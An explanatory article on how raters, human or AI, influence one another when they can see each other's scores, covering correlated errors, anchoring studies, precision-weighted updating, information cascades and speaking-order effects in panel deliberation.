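# How raters influence one another when they can see each other's scores

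## What changes when raters can see each other's scores

Organisations often have to judge things that no instrument can measure, such as the merit of a grant application, the place of a job on a pay scale or the quality of an AI model's answer. They commonly have several raters, who may be people or AI models, score the same item and then combine the scores. A rater's *private score* is the one they would give without seeing anyone else's, and their *stated score* is the one they report. The two can differ under *visible scoring*, which is any arrangement in which a rater sees others' scores before giving or revising their own. Later scores then tend to move toward earlier ones.

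As a running example, suppose three raters, A, B and C, score one item on a scale from 1 to 10, and their private scores are 4, 5 and 7. An *aggregation rule* turns these scores into a single result. The mean gives 5.33, and the median, the middle score, gives 5. As long as all three raters report their private scores, the order in which they speak doesn't affect the result.

### How many raters a panel is worth

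One reason to use several raters is that one rater's score is a poor predictor of another's. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* lists single-rater reliabilities (roughly, the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposals) of 0.19 for the sciences, 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences, and about 0.23 in a study of medical research. Other studies found much closer agreement, including one with a reliability of 0.80. Funders also want more expertise than two or three assigned reviewers can provide, according to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*.

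Averaging weak individual judgements can produce an accurate one. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recounts an early laboratory experiment in which Gordon (1924) had 200 people rank ten items by weight. The typical person's ranking correlated 0.41 with the true ranking, and the average of all the rankings correlated 0.94.

Averaging improves accuracy because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the item in the running example deserves a 6. A is then 2 points too low, B is 1 point too low and C is 1 point too high, so the mean of 5.33 misses by only 0.67, less than any single rater. If C were as severe as the other two and gave a 5, all the errors would be in the same direction and the mean would miss by 1.33. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) similarly states that a crowd deciding by majority vote generally beats its members if they do better than chance and their errors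 are not highly correlated.

There is a standard way to put a number on this. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between two raters' errors across many items: it is 0 if one rater's mistakes have no relation to the other's, and 1 if the two always err together in the same proportion. Suppose that n raters make errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and that every pair has the same ρ. The variance of their mean error is then

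(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With independent errors the second factor is 1 and the variance falls in proportion to the number of raters. With positive ρ it falls more slowly. Asking how many independent raters would give the same variance leads to the *effective number of raters*:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five raters with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 5/3, or about 1.67, independent raters. Adding more raters with the same correlation hardly helps, since a hundred are equivalent to only 1.98 and no number can exceed 1/ρ, which is 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived the general result that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

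ρ is the correlation between raters' errors, meaning what is left of their scores after subtracting the item's true merit. It is easy to confuse with the correlation between the scores themselves. Two excellent raters will give highly correlated scores because both can tell good items from bad, and that is not a problem. To estimate ρ, one needs a trusted answer to compare the scores with, which most panels lack.

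Where trusted answers exist, the information lost to correlation between judges can be large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models decide, for each of 1,000 items, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. A second method that does not assume equal correlations gave almost the same figure. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a mean correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. They warn that this figure measures lost information. It does not predict how often a majority vote will be right, or mean that three or four judges could replace the ten.

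In both studies each model judged the items separately. Raters who can't see one another's scores can still make the same errors, because they had the same training or because the same feature of an item misleads them all. Letting raters see the scores adds another source of dependence.

### The order of raters and the order of items

In *simultaneous scoring*, all raters commit to a score before anyone reveals one, but they need not commit at the same moment. In *sequential scoring*, raters state their scores one after another, and later raters know the earlier scores.

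Suppose raters A, B and C have private scores of 4, 5 and 7, and each later rater moves halfway from their private score to the first score they hear. If C goes first and says 7, A says 5.5 and B says 6, for a mean of 6.17. If A goes first and says 4, B says 4.5 and C says 5.5, for a mean of 4.67. The means differ by 1.5 points even though the private scores are the same. This is a *rater-order effect*, a change in the panel's result caused by which rater scores or speaks first.

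The halfway rule is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple, and real raters may move much less. When raters score simultaneously, each has a third of the weight in the mean. Under the halfway rule, the first rater has two thirds and the other two have a sixth each, because half of each later score comes from the first. If the three private scores have independent errors of the same size, this weighted mean has the same variance as a simple mean of two independent scores rather than three. The gap between the highest and lowest score also shrinks from 3 points to 1.5, so the result looks more certain even though it is less reliable. The extra weight would do no harm if the first rater were much better informed than the others, but speaking in order of seniority or seat doesn't guarantee that.

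Real procedures often mix the two arrangements. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), three assigned reviewers score each grant application before the panel meets. *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) describes how the three then state their preliminary scores aloud and summarise their critiques, the panel discusses the application, and the three announce their final scores. The remaining panellists write down their own scores without announcing them, but they are expected to stay within the range of the final scores just announced and to tell the others if they go outside it. These written scores are not private in the sense used here, because the panellists have already heard the three reviewers' scores twice.

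The order of the items can matter too. A rater who never sees a colleague's score may still judge the tenth application differently because of the score they gave the ninth. Panels do this too. *The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions* analysed 588 funding decisions at a large professional service firm, where a five-member panel considered research and development projects in an effectively random order. A project that came right after a funded one received a share of its requested money about 23% smaller than it otherwise would have. Item order and rater order have separate effects, and changing one order would not remove the effect of the other. From here on, "order" means the order of raters.

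### Why agreement is not accuracy

Most panels have no trusted answer to check against, so they tend to rely on agreement. If three people all give an application a 6, the panel infers that 6 is probably about right. This inference is reasonable when the three scored independently and their errors are unrelated, and it weakens as either condition fails. It can weaken even when raters can't see each other's scores. When Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same average accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time.

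Raters who can see each other's scores may agree only because they can see them. Researchers can test for this without knowing the right scores by giving the same items to several groups that never meet and comparing the results. If discussion helps people find the right score, scores from different groups should also move closer together. If discussion only makes people agree with their own group, each group will settle on its own answer.

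Hofer and colleagues (2000) made this comparison with doctors. Thirteen board-certified physicians completed 741 reviews of records from 95 hospital patients who had suffered serious adverse events linked to abnormal laboratory results. Each physician first rated alone how far medical care had caused the event and how good the care leading up to it had been. The physicians then discussed their differences in pairs, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated the record again. For cause, reliability rose from 0.46 to 0.71 within pairs and from 0.36 to 0.40 between physicians from different pairs. For overall quality of care, it rose from 0.35 to 0.58 within pairs and from 0.14 to 0.17 between physicians from different pairs.

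After discussion, physicians agreed much more with their partners about the reviews, but only slightly more with physicians who had taken part in a different conversation. Agreement was also higher within pairs than across them before the discussions, which suggests that regular partners had picked up each other's standards. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, take the result as a hint that the physicians reached consensus for some reason other than having found the right answer. It is probably no more than a hint, because even agreement between separate groups doesn't establish accuracy. Every group may share the same blind spot, and the experiment had no independent record of which ratings were correct. The result does, however, undermine the use of agreement within a group as evidence that discussion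 has improved the scores.

Pier and colleagues found a stronger version of the pattern in grant review. They recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers for four constructed panels, which reviewed applications from the same pool of 25 real ones. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Average alpha within panels rose from 0.090 for the preliminary scores to 0.665 for the final ones, while alpha between panels fell from 0.231 to −0.052. The researchers had expected the panels to move closer together. For one application, three panels began with average scores of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 on a nine-point scale where lower is better, and finished at 2.0, 2.9 and 5.0.

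The fall in agreement between panels should be treated with some caution. Only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel, and the widening of the gap between panels narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Each panel also discussed only the half of its applications with the best preliminary scores. Those scores therefore fell within a narrow range, and they would probably have spread out somewhat afterwards whatever the panel members said to each other. The rise in agreement within panels is much larger and appears in all four panels.

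Some panels have little disagreement to remove. According to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, expert raters of proposals for the European Union's Marie Curie research grants already agreed closely in their independent assessments, and their consensus meetings changed little. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* reviews studies, some of which estimate that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line, though this still matters to applicants near that line.

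### Four processes behind the same movement

Suppose rater C would have given an item a 7, but says 6 after hearing a 4 and a 5 from the other raters. At least four processes could explain the change. One is anchoring, in which seeing or hearing a number before making a judgement shifts the judgement toward that number. C may also be learning, having taken the two low scores as evidence of a flaw that C missed. Or C may still think the item deserves a 7 but feel pressure to agree, because being the only one to disagree is unpleasant or risky. Finally, C may be bargaining, choosing whichever score will best move the panel's result toward the one C wants, which on another occasion could mean saying 9.

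Several of these can act at once, even in one rater. In the study by Pier and colleagues, one panel opened with scores of 1, 5 and 3 for the same application and ended with 2, 3 and 3. The reviewer who moved from 5 to 3 pointed to strengths that the first reviewer had described and admitted that he had been too harsh. That sounds like learning, but he may also have been giving in while saving face. The first reviewer said she was changing her score from 1 to 2 but gave no reason.

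## How a stated number pulls later scores toward it

Anchoring is the easiest of the four processes to study in isolation, because an experimenter can use a number that nobody could learn from, feel pressured by or bargain over. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each quantity, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true value was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. The median estimate of that percentage was 25 in the group that started from 10, and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

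An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from that partial product, which is smaller when the sequence starts at 1. A rater's impression of an application's first page could affect the final score in the same way.

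### Measuring the pull

The usual measure is the *anchoring index*, which compares a group that saw a high anchor with a group that saw a low one:

(estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

In the United Nations example, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates ended up as far apart as the anchors.

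A simpler measure for a single rater is how far they move toward the score they see, as a share of the gap between that score and the one they would give alone. Suppose C would give an item a 7 alone but says 6 after seeing A's 4. C has moved 1 point across a 3-point gap, a share of one third. The halfway rule in the earlier example corresponds to a share of one half.

The two measures agree if everyone responds to anchors in the same way. Let w be the share of the gap that each rater crosses, p the rater's private score and a the anchor. The stated score is then

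(1 − w)p + wa.

Two groups with the same average private score will differ only in the second term, by w times the difference between their anchors. Dividing the gap between the groups by the difference between their anchors gives an anchoring index of w.

The one-rater measure is harder to use in practice. Once C has seen the 4, nobody can observe what C would have said without it. Asking C for a score beforehand helps, but C may then anchor on that score. Ordinary inconsistency also distorts the measure more when the gap is small. A rater who says 5 on Monday, sees a 4, and says 4 on Tuesday has crossed the entire gap, but might have said 4 anyway. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* states the general problem in its title, and labeling a particular rater as easily anchored from a few scores would be unwise. Comparing large groups with randomly assigned anchors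 avoids most of these problems.

### Three explanations

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. In a common version of this account, they stop at the first value that seems reasonable. Suppose C would regard any score from 6 to 8 as defensible. Starting from A's 4, C rejects 5 and stops at 6. Starting from a 9, C would have stopped at 8. The pull should therefore be stronger when C is unsure, because C then finds a wider range of scores defensible, and the nearest of them is closer to the anchor. It should also be stronger when C is rushed or distracted, since adjusting takes effort.

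Another possibility is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. To decide whether the item deserves a 4, C has to imagine that it does, and this brings its weaknesses to mind. C is still thinking of them when choosing a score, so C's opinion of the item really has fallen. If so, C's written comments should become more critical too, and C should also rate the item lower on another scale that nobody had mentioned.

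Alternatively, the anchor may change how C reads the scale without changing C's opinion of the item. To someone who has just been thinking about a 4, a 7 seems like a higher mark than it did before, so C now expresses the same opinion with a 6. This theory, called scale distortion, predicts that C's comments would stay the same, as would C's judgment of which of two items is better. The distortion should also be brief, because thinking about a different number on the same scale would replace it with a new distortion.

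Bahník (2021) tested this last prediction in *Anchoring without scale distortion*. Participants compared thirteen objects with thirteen random anchors, all on the same scale, before estimating the objects' attributes. The later anchors should have wiped out the distortion caused by the earlier ones, yet the estimates still followed each object's own anchor. Scale distortion can't explain this result, though it may contribute to anchoring elsewhere.

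The evidence on adjustment is mixed. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants. Anchoring was stronger when participants were under mental load and when the anchor was more extreme. A page break between the anchor and the estimate made little or no difference. The metastudy concludes that adjustment, or an account based on noise in people's judgements, fits the results better than selective recall. But Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no evidence that people adjust in a single direction away from the anchor, as C does in the example above. The simple step-by-step version of the adjustment account is therefore doubtful, even if people do use the anchor as some kind of starting point.

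On a panel, more time to think should help raters who adjust too little from the stated number, but it would not help raters whose sense of the scale has shifted. Those raters would do better to compare items directly.

### How large the effect is

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, pooled 2,601 effect sizes, 1,280 of which compared high anchors with low ones. It found an overall Hedges' g of 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers, with a small correction for sample size. If raters' private scores for an item had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an effect of this size would put the high-anchor and low-anchor groups about 1.24 points apart.

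Published studies may exaggerate the effect because null results are harder to publish. An earlier preprint of the meta-analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reported that correcting for this made only a small difference. The journal version describes the publication bias as extensive but still finds a large effect after allowing for it.

The average effect is a poor guide to any particular setting, because about 94% of the variation between the pooled results reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. The effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it measured something other than the quantity in question, and when participants came across it without having to compare it with anything. The meta-analysis also found weaker effects in studies that offered incentives or tried to debias participants.

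It is less clear that incentives themselves weaken anchoring, because studies that pay for accuracy may differ from other studies in many ways. The metastudy tested this more directly by varying incentives within one experiment. It found a small or null effect, which agrees with Tversky and Kahneman's original result, so a panel probably shouldn't expect high stakes alone to protect its scores from anchoring.

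Economists have had similar trouble establishing the size of the effect. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviewed 53 studies of how much people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it. Early studies found strong and consistent anchoring, but later ones found weaker and less consistent effects. These prices resemble ratings more closely than the United Nations question does, because there is no correct answer to look up.

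### Anchoring in ratings

Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2023), in *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings*, studied anchoring in an online rating task with 246 participants. Each participant saw an unnumbered slider with an interval marked on it and estimated a product's quality, which was equally likely to lie anywhere in the interval. Participants earned more for closer estimates, so the best answer was always the middle of the interval. Some saw a suggested rating at the top of the slider, some saw one at the bottom, and others saw the average rating from their own group of five in the previous round. None of these ratings contained useful information, because the experimenters drew each round's interval independently.

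Participants who saw no suggestion gave ratings that averaged 2.7% of the interval's width above its middle. The figure was 5.8% with the high suggestion, 4.9% with the low one and 6.9% with the group average. Only the ratings given with the high suggestion or the group average differed significantly from those given with no suggestion. Oezcelik and Tolksdorf conclude that high anchors inflate ratings and that low anchors have no effect.

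The low suggestion was also followed by slightly higher ratings, so part of the apparent effect of the high anchor might come from having any suggestion on the screen. The high and low groups' ratings ended up less than 1% of the interval's width apart, even though their anchors were at opposite ends of the slider. The anchoring index, which compares these two groups directly, would therefore be close to zero.

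The results for the group average are more convincing, because the average changed from round to round and the ratings changed with it. Participants moved about 8% of the way from the best answer toward the average. The shift was about 10% when the average was too high and about 2% when it was too low, though the 2% was not distinguishable from zero. These estimates exclude cases in which participants simply accepted the suggested rating, but including them did not change the findings.

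A stated number pulls researchers' ratings of one another's work by a similar amount. In *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, Bornmann and Ganser (2025) asked 12,041 scientists to rate the quality of a paper they had once cited, on a scale from 1 to 100. Some saw a random access code for the questionnaire, and others saw the paper's true citation count. Some people in each of these groups were also told that the number might act as an anchor. Everyone who saw a number first said whether the paper's quality was higher or lower than that number, and then rated the paper. A control group rated papers without seeing a number.

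The analysis compared ratings of the same paper by different people. Raising the access code by 10 points raised the rating by about 1 point among respondents who had not been warned, and by 0.7 points among those who had. These figures correspond to anchoring indices of about 0.10 and 0.07, far below the 0.36 in the United Nations example. If C responded to A's 4 to the same degree as the unwarned respondents, C's score would fall from 7 to about 6.7. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups is small enough to be due to chance, so the warning may not have helped at all. Fewer than 3% of invited scientists took part, so the respondents may not be typical, but random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair.

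Bornmann and Ganser found no significant relation between how well respondents knew the paper and how strongly the stated number pulled their scores. In the metastudy, people who felt they knew more about a subject did anchor less, but the participants were not specialists judging work in their own field.

An earlier survey by the same group, reported in *Anchoring effects in the assessment of papers* (Bornmann, Ganser and Tekles, 2023), found no effect of the access code. Respondents only had to type the code in, whereas those in the later survey had to compare it with the paper's quality. The surveys differed in other ways too, but this contrast fits the weak results for incidental anchors in the meta-analysis. A number may have little effect until someone considers it as a possible answer, and a colleague's score for the same item on the same scale is always a possible answer.

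The citation counts had no statistically significant effect when the analysis compared ratings of the same paper. The estimate for respondents without a warning was 0.035, but its margin of error includes an effect of about 0.08, so the counts could still have had an effect like that of the codes. Without the same-paper comparison, higher counts went with higher ratings, presumably because better papers attract more citations. Similarly, A's and C's scores in a panel can rise and fall together even if A doesn't influence C.

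### Anchoring on one's own first score

Raters who revise their scores may also be anchored by the score they gave first. Reviewers for computer science conferences rarely change their scores after reading the authors' replies. At one large conference in 2016, reviewers changed the scores in fewer than 10% of reviews, perhaps because the replies were unconvincing or because the reviewers were anchored to their first scores.

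In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial to test whether reviewers anchor on their own first scores. They recruited 108 researchers, mostly doctoral students in computing, to review an invented paper. The control group saw an animated chart in which the paper's method improved a score by 0.4 on a five-point scale. The other group saw the chart frozen on its first frame, where the improvement was only 0.02. After this group submitted its reviews, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, had them reload the page and invited them to revise. The fault was clearly not the authors' mistake, so reviewers had no reason to hold it against the paper. If they anchored, their revised scores should have stayed below the control group's.

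| Score | Before revision | After revision | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Quality of the paper's evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring on either score. The result for the evaluation score is fairly informative, because reviewers closed the gap completely and the data are hard to reconcile with no movement. The result for the overall score is much less informative. Reviewers closed about three quarters of the gap, which would leave a pull of about a quarter, but the margin of error is wide enough to include the full gap that existed before anyone revised. The trial is therefore evidence against reviewers being stuck on their first scores, but it can't rule out a moderate pull.

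The setting also made it unusually easy for reviewers to revise their scores. They had an obvious reason to change their minds that did not reflect badly on them, and an experimenter on the call asked them to look again. A panellist who has already defended a score in front of colleagues may find it harder to change, but embarrassment would then be as likely a cause as anchoring.

### Anchors in groups

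Group discussion does not always correct an anchor, even though members can challenge it and bring up facts that point elsewhere. *The anchoring-bias in groups* (de Wilde, Ten Velden and De Dreu, 2018) reports three studies of groups making numerical decisions, in which groups whose members were cooperating were susceptible to anchors. The effect was smaller when groups had to answer for how they reached a decision, and when members were motivated to compete.

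The researchers also looked at how the anchor affected the group's decision. They found that it influenced members' individual preferences quickly and early on. They found no evidence that it biased the discussion by leading members to mention mostly facts that fitted it. A balanced discussion may therefore come too late, because members already hold anchored opinions when it begins. In the NIH procedure, for example, most panellists hear three preliminary scores before the general discussion.

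The finding on accountability is the more useful of the two for a scoring panel. Members who expect to explain their reasoning may examine their first reaction to a number more carefully, whereas payment for accuracy gives them no particular reason to do so. Competition could work by making members suspicious of any number that doesn't suit them, but it also gives them a reason to misreport their scores, which makes an opening score something like a first offer in a negotiation.

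### When the number is a colleague's score

One objection to applying these experiments to panels is that A's 4, unlike a spin of a wheel, contains information about the application. If A noticed a flaw that C missed, C is right to come down from 7, and calling the movement a bias would be a mistake.

The objection is right that moving toward a colleague's score is not in itself an error, and that how far C should move depends on how accurate A is compared with C. But the movement isn't necessarily all learning, because ratings also moved toward the access codes, which contained no information about the papers. Respondents might have assumed the code was relevant because the questionnaire asked them to compare it with the paper's quality, which psychologists call conversational inference. That seems unlikely for the respondents who had been told that the number might act as an anchor, and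 their ratings moved too.

People can also find a colleague's score informative when it isn't. Oezcelik and Tolksdorf showed participants three kinds of suggested rating, all equally useless for the task, and asked how helpful and informative they had found them and how much they had used them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group average scored 0.37, compared with 0.19 for the high suggestion and 0.25 for the low one. Participants who trusted the average more seemed to follow it more closely, though the experiment was too small to establish this on its own.

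An experimenter could separate the effect of the number from the effect of its source by describing the same number differently to different groups. One group would see a 4 and be told it was drawn at random, a second would be told it was a colleague's score, and a third would see no number. Suppose the groups' average scores were 6.7, 6 and 7, respectively. The number alone would account for a drop of 0.3 points, and the belief that it came from a colleague for another 0.7. The experiment would not show how much of that 0.7 came from learning from the colleague's score and how much, if any, came from pressure to agree.

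The 0.3 would probably understate anchoring on a real colleague's score, because less informative anchors had a weaker pull in the metastudy. C may start from A's 4 because it is informative, and then adjust too little. In that case, the total movement can't be divided into one amount from anchoring and another from learning.

Even when C is right to learn from A, changing C's score may not help the panel, because A's 4 then affects the mean both directly and through C's score.

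## Learning from other raters' scores

If C privately gives an application a 7 and then hears A's 4, C has two estimates of the same thing, and a standard formula gives the best way to combine them.

### How far to move

Suppose the two raters' errors are independent and average zero, so that neither rater is habitually harsh or generous. Let σ₁² be the variance of C's errors and σ₂² the variance of A's. The weighted average with the smallest error is then

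(C's score / σ₁² + A's score / σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Statisticians call 1 divided by a variance the *precision*, so this is a precision-weighted average. If A and C are equally reliable, C should state the simple mean of 7 and 4, which is 5.5. If A's errors have half the variance of C's, A's score gets twice the weight and C should state 5. If C's errors have half the variance of A's, C should state 6.

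The assumption about harshness affects what score C should state. If C knows from past panels that A scores about 1.5 points lower than C on the same items, A's 4 corresponds to a 5.5 on C's scale. C should then average 7 with 5.5 and state 6.25.

Raters' errors are often correlated, and a supplement to Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, in *Social Influence among Experts*, derives the best weights for that case. If c is the covariance of the two raters' errors, the weight on the other rater's score is

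(σ₁² − c) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c).

When the raters are equally reliable, this is one half whatever the correlation, so C should still state 5.5. But C gains less by doing so, because correlated errors cancel less.

The weight can be negative. Suppose A's errors are typically twice the size of C's and have a correlation of 0.6 with them. A then tends to make larger versions of C's mistakes, so a very low score from A suggests that a shared mistake has pulled C's score down too. The formula gives A a weight of about −0.08, so C should move slightly away from A, to 7.23. This is probably rare, because it requires both a high correlation and a large difference in reliability. In nearly every other case, a rater who wants to be accurate should move at least a little toward a colleague's score, by the same share of the gap whether that score is higher or lower.

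### Counting the first score more than once

The formula works well for a single colleague's private score, but in sequential scoring most of the scores a rater hears are not private. Suppose A, B and C speak in that order, and each wants to be accurate and regards the others as equally reliable. A states a private score of 4. B has a private score of 5, averages it with A's 4, and states 4.5. C has a private score of 7. If C treats the 4 and 4.5 as two independent opinions and averages them with the 7, C states 15.5 / 3, or about 5.17.

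C has counted A's opinion twice, because half of B's 4.5 came from A. The mean of the three stated scores is 4.56, compared with 5.33 for the private scores. If the same raters speak in the reverse order, they state 7, 6 and 5.67, for a mean of 6.22.

As under the halfway rule, A's private score makes up half of each later score and so has two thirds of the weight in the mean. B's private score now has two ninths and C's has one ninth. Adding raters would not solve the problem, because if everyone follows C's method, the first rater's private score still makes up half of every later score. The first rater would have 55% of the weight in the mean on a panel of ten, and more than half on a panel of any size.

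A more careful C could recognize that B's 4.5 was the average of A's 4 and B's private score, and so infer that B's private score was 5. C would then average 4, 5 and 7 and state 5.33, the mean of the three private scores.

| How the third rater treats earlier scores | Stated scores, A first | Mean | Stated scores, C first | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All raters state private scores | 4, 5, 7 | 5.33 | 7, 5, 4 | 5.33 |
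| As independent opinions | 4, 4.5, 5.17 | 4.56 | 7, 6, 5.67 | 6.22 |
| Works out the private scores | 4, 4.5, 5.33 | 4.61 | 7, 6, 5.33 | 6.11 |

Even then, the mean of the stated scores is only 4.61. C has combined everyone's information correctly, but the panel averages C's score with two earlier scores that contain less information, and A's opinion is in all three. On a panel of ten such careful raters, the first rater's opinion would still have about 29% of the weight instead of 10%. A panel could avoid this by using the last score as its result, but it would then depend entirely on the last rater's inference being right.

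To make that inference, C has to know that B gave A's score a weight of exactly one half. If B had ignored A, B's private score would have been 4.5, and if B had given A's score a weight of three quarters, it would have been 6. If the scale allows only whole numbers, B has to round to 4 or 5, and C can no longer tell what B privately thought.

### Information cascades

Rounding is most severe when raters can only vote yes or no. Sensible people voting in sequence may then stop contributing any information, as Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* showed in 1992.

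Suppose a panel votes on whether to fund a proposal that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each rater privately forms a favourable or unfavourable impression, which is right 70% of the time. The raters vote one after another, and each hears the earlier votes but not the reasons for them.

The first rater has only their own impression and votes according to it. The second rater can therefore infer that impression from the vote. If the second rater's own impression agrees, they vote the same way. If it disagrees, the two impressions cancel out, and in the version by Bikhchandani and colleagues the second rater tosses a coin.

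Suppose the first two raters have both voted to reject, but the third has a favourable impression. The first vote certainly reflects an unfavourable impression. The second probably does too, but it may have come from a coin toss. Together they slightly outweigh the third rater's favourable impression, and the probability that the proposal is bad is about 57%. The third rater should therefore vote to reject, just as they would have with an unfavourable impression.

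The fourth rater knows this, so they learn nothing from the third vote. They are in the same position as the third rater and should also vote to reject, regardless of their private opinion. So should every rater after them. This is an *information cascade*. Any rater in it with a favourable impression is *herding*, which means following earlier raters against one's own private judgement.

Each of these raters is doing their best with what they know, but the group does badly. If the first two votes differ, they cancel out and the third rater starts afresh, so a long enough sequence will almost certainly end in a cascade. The cascade is on the right answer about 75% of the time, which is barely better than one rater voting alone. If eleven such raters voted simultaneously, the majority would be right about 92% of the time.

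Banerjee's introductory example is more extreme. A hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B, and general opinion slightly favours A. Ninety-nine of them have private information that B is better, but the one whose information favours A chooses first. The second person's information cancels out the first person's, so the second person follows general opinion and also chooses A. The third person learns nothing from the second choice, and all one hundred end up at A.

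Cascades are also easy to break, because every rater can work out how little evidence supports them. In the funding example, a third rater known to be right 90% of the time would vote to fund after two rejections, and later raters would learn from that vote. A long run of identical votes may therefore look much stronger than it is.

A numerical score reveals more about a rater's private opinion than a yes/no vote does. Suppose the panel funds anything that deserves at least a 6, and the careful C described above has worked out that the private scores average 5.33. In a yes/no vote, C would vote to reject, just as C would have with a private score of 2. If C instead gives a score of 5.33, a fourth rater can work out that C's private score was 7, even though C's stated score has moved toward the others.

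A ten-point scale gives less protection against cascades as the panel grows. Suppose nine raters' private scores average 4 and the tenth rater privately thinks 7. The average of all ten is 4.3, so the tenth rater rounds it and states 4. The tenth rater would also have stated 4 with a private score of 4, so the other raters can't tell which private score was behind it. A cascade can therefore still develop, though it takes more raters than in a yes/no vote. Researchers have studied how often real panels herd, including in drug advisory committees.

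### When raters discuss over several rounds

In both examples each rater speaks only once. In *Anchoring in Deliberations*, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018) modeled a discussion and found that the first speaker still has the most influence, even though that speaker hears everyone else and can change their mind.

In their model, a group has to agree on a number. Each member begins with a private value. The first speaker announces theirs and gives reasons for it, and the others immediately update their values. The second speaker then announces their updated value, everyone else updates again, and so on until all have spoken. The group repeats the round, in the same order, until it reaches a consensus. If it hasn't done so after a fixed number of rounds, it takes the average.

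In the simplest case, raters consider one another equally reliable, so each listener moves halfway to the score just announced. Suppose A, B and C have private scores of 4, 5 and 7. A announces 4, which moves B to 4.5 and C to 5.5. B then announces 4.5, which moves A to 4.25 and C to 5. Finally, C announces 5, which moves A to 4.625 and B to 4.75. After this first round, the gap between the highest and lowest score has shrunk from 3 points to 0.375, and further rounds bring everyone to 4.71.

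Hartmann and Rafiee Rad prove that such a group always converges and that each speaker has half the influence of the one before. In a group of three, the weights on the private scores are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If C speaks first and A last, the consensus is 6.0 instead of 4.71. The first speaker always has a little over half the weight, even in a large group, while the last of ten speakers has about 0.1%.

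Hartmann and Rafiee Rad attribute the effect to the structure of the discussion, not to any cognitive limitation of its members. The members of the model are not stubborn, biased or bad at arithmetic, but they do make the double-counting mistake described earlier. When B announces 4.5, C moves halfway to it as though it were new evidence, although half of it comes from A's 4, which C has already taken into account. Members who kept track of this would need only one round to work out all the private scores, and the speaking order would not affect their consensus. The model is therefore better evidence about people who average as they go along than about fully rational ones.

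The result also depends on how far listeners move. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad show that earlier speakers keep their advantage if listeners give their own view slightly more weight than the speaker's. If listeners move only a fifth of the way, the first, second and third speakers have weights of about 41%, 33% and 26%. The consensus is 5.11 if A speaks first and 5.56 if C does, so the order still matters, but much less.

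Hartmann and Rafiee Rad simulated groups whose members differ in reliability. Members classify themselves and each other as high, medium or low in reliability, and their estimates of one another are imperfect but improve from round to round. A listener moves halfway toward a speaker in the same class, a quarter of the way toward a speaker one class below, and three quarters of the way toward a speaker one class above. A listener adopts the value of a speaker two classes above and ignores a speaker two classes below. A listener who moves toward a more reliable speaker is treated from then on as equally reliable, which helps an early opinion spread.

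The simulations recorded how often the consensus ended up closer to the first speaker's private value than to anyone else's. The most reliable member of a group had much more influence when speaking first than when speaking in the middle or last. The first speaker still had noticeable influence when everyone else was more reliable, for instance when the first speaker's reliability was 0.6 and everyone else's was 0.9. Using seven or ten classes instead of three reduced an unreliable first speaker's influence but did not eliminate it.

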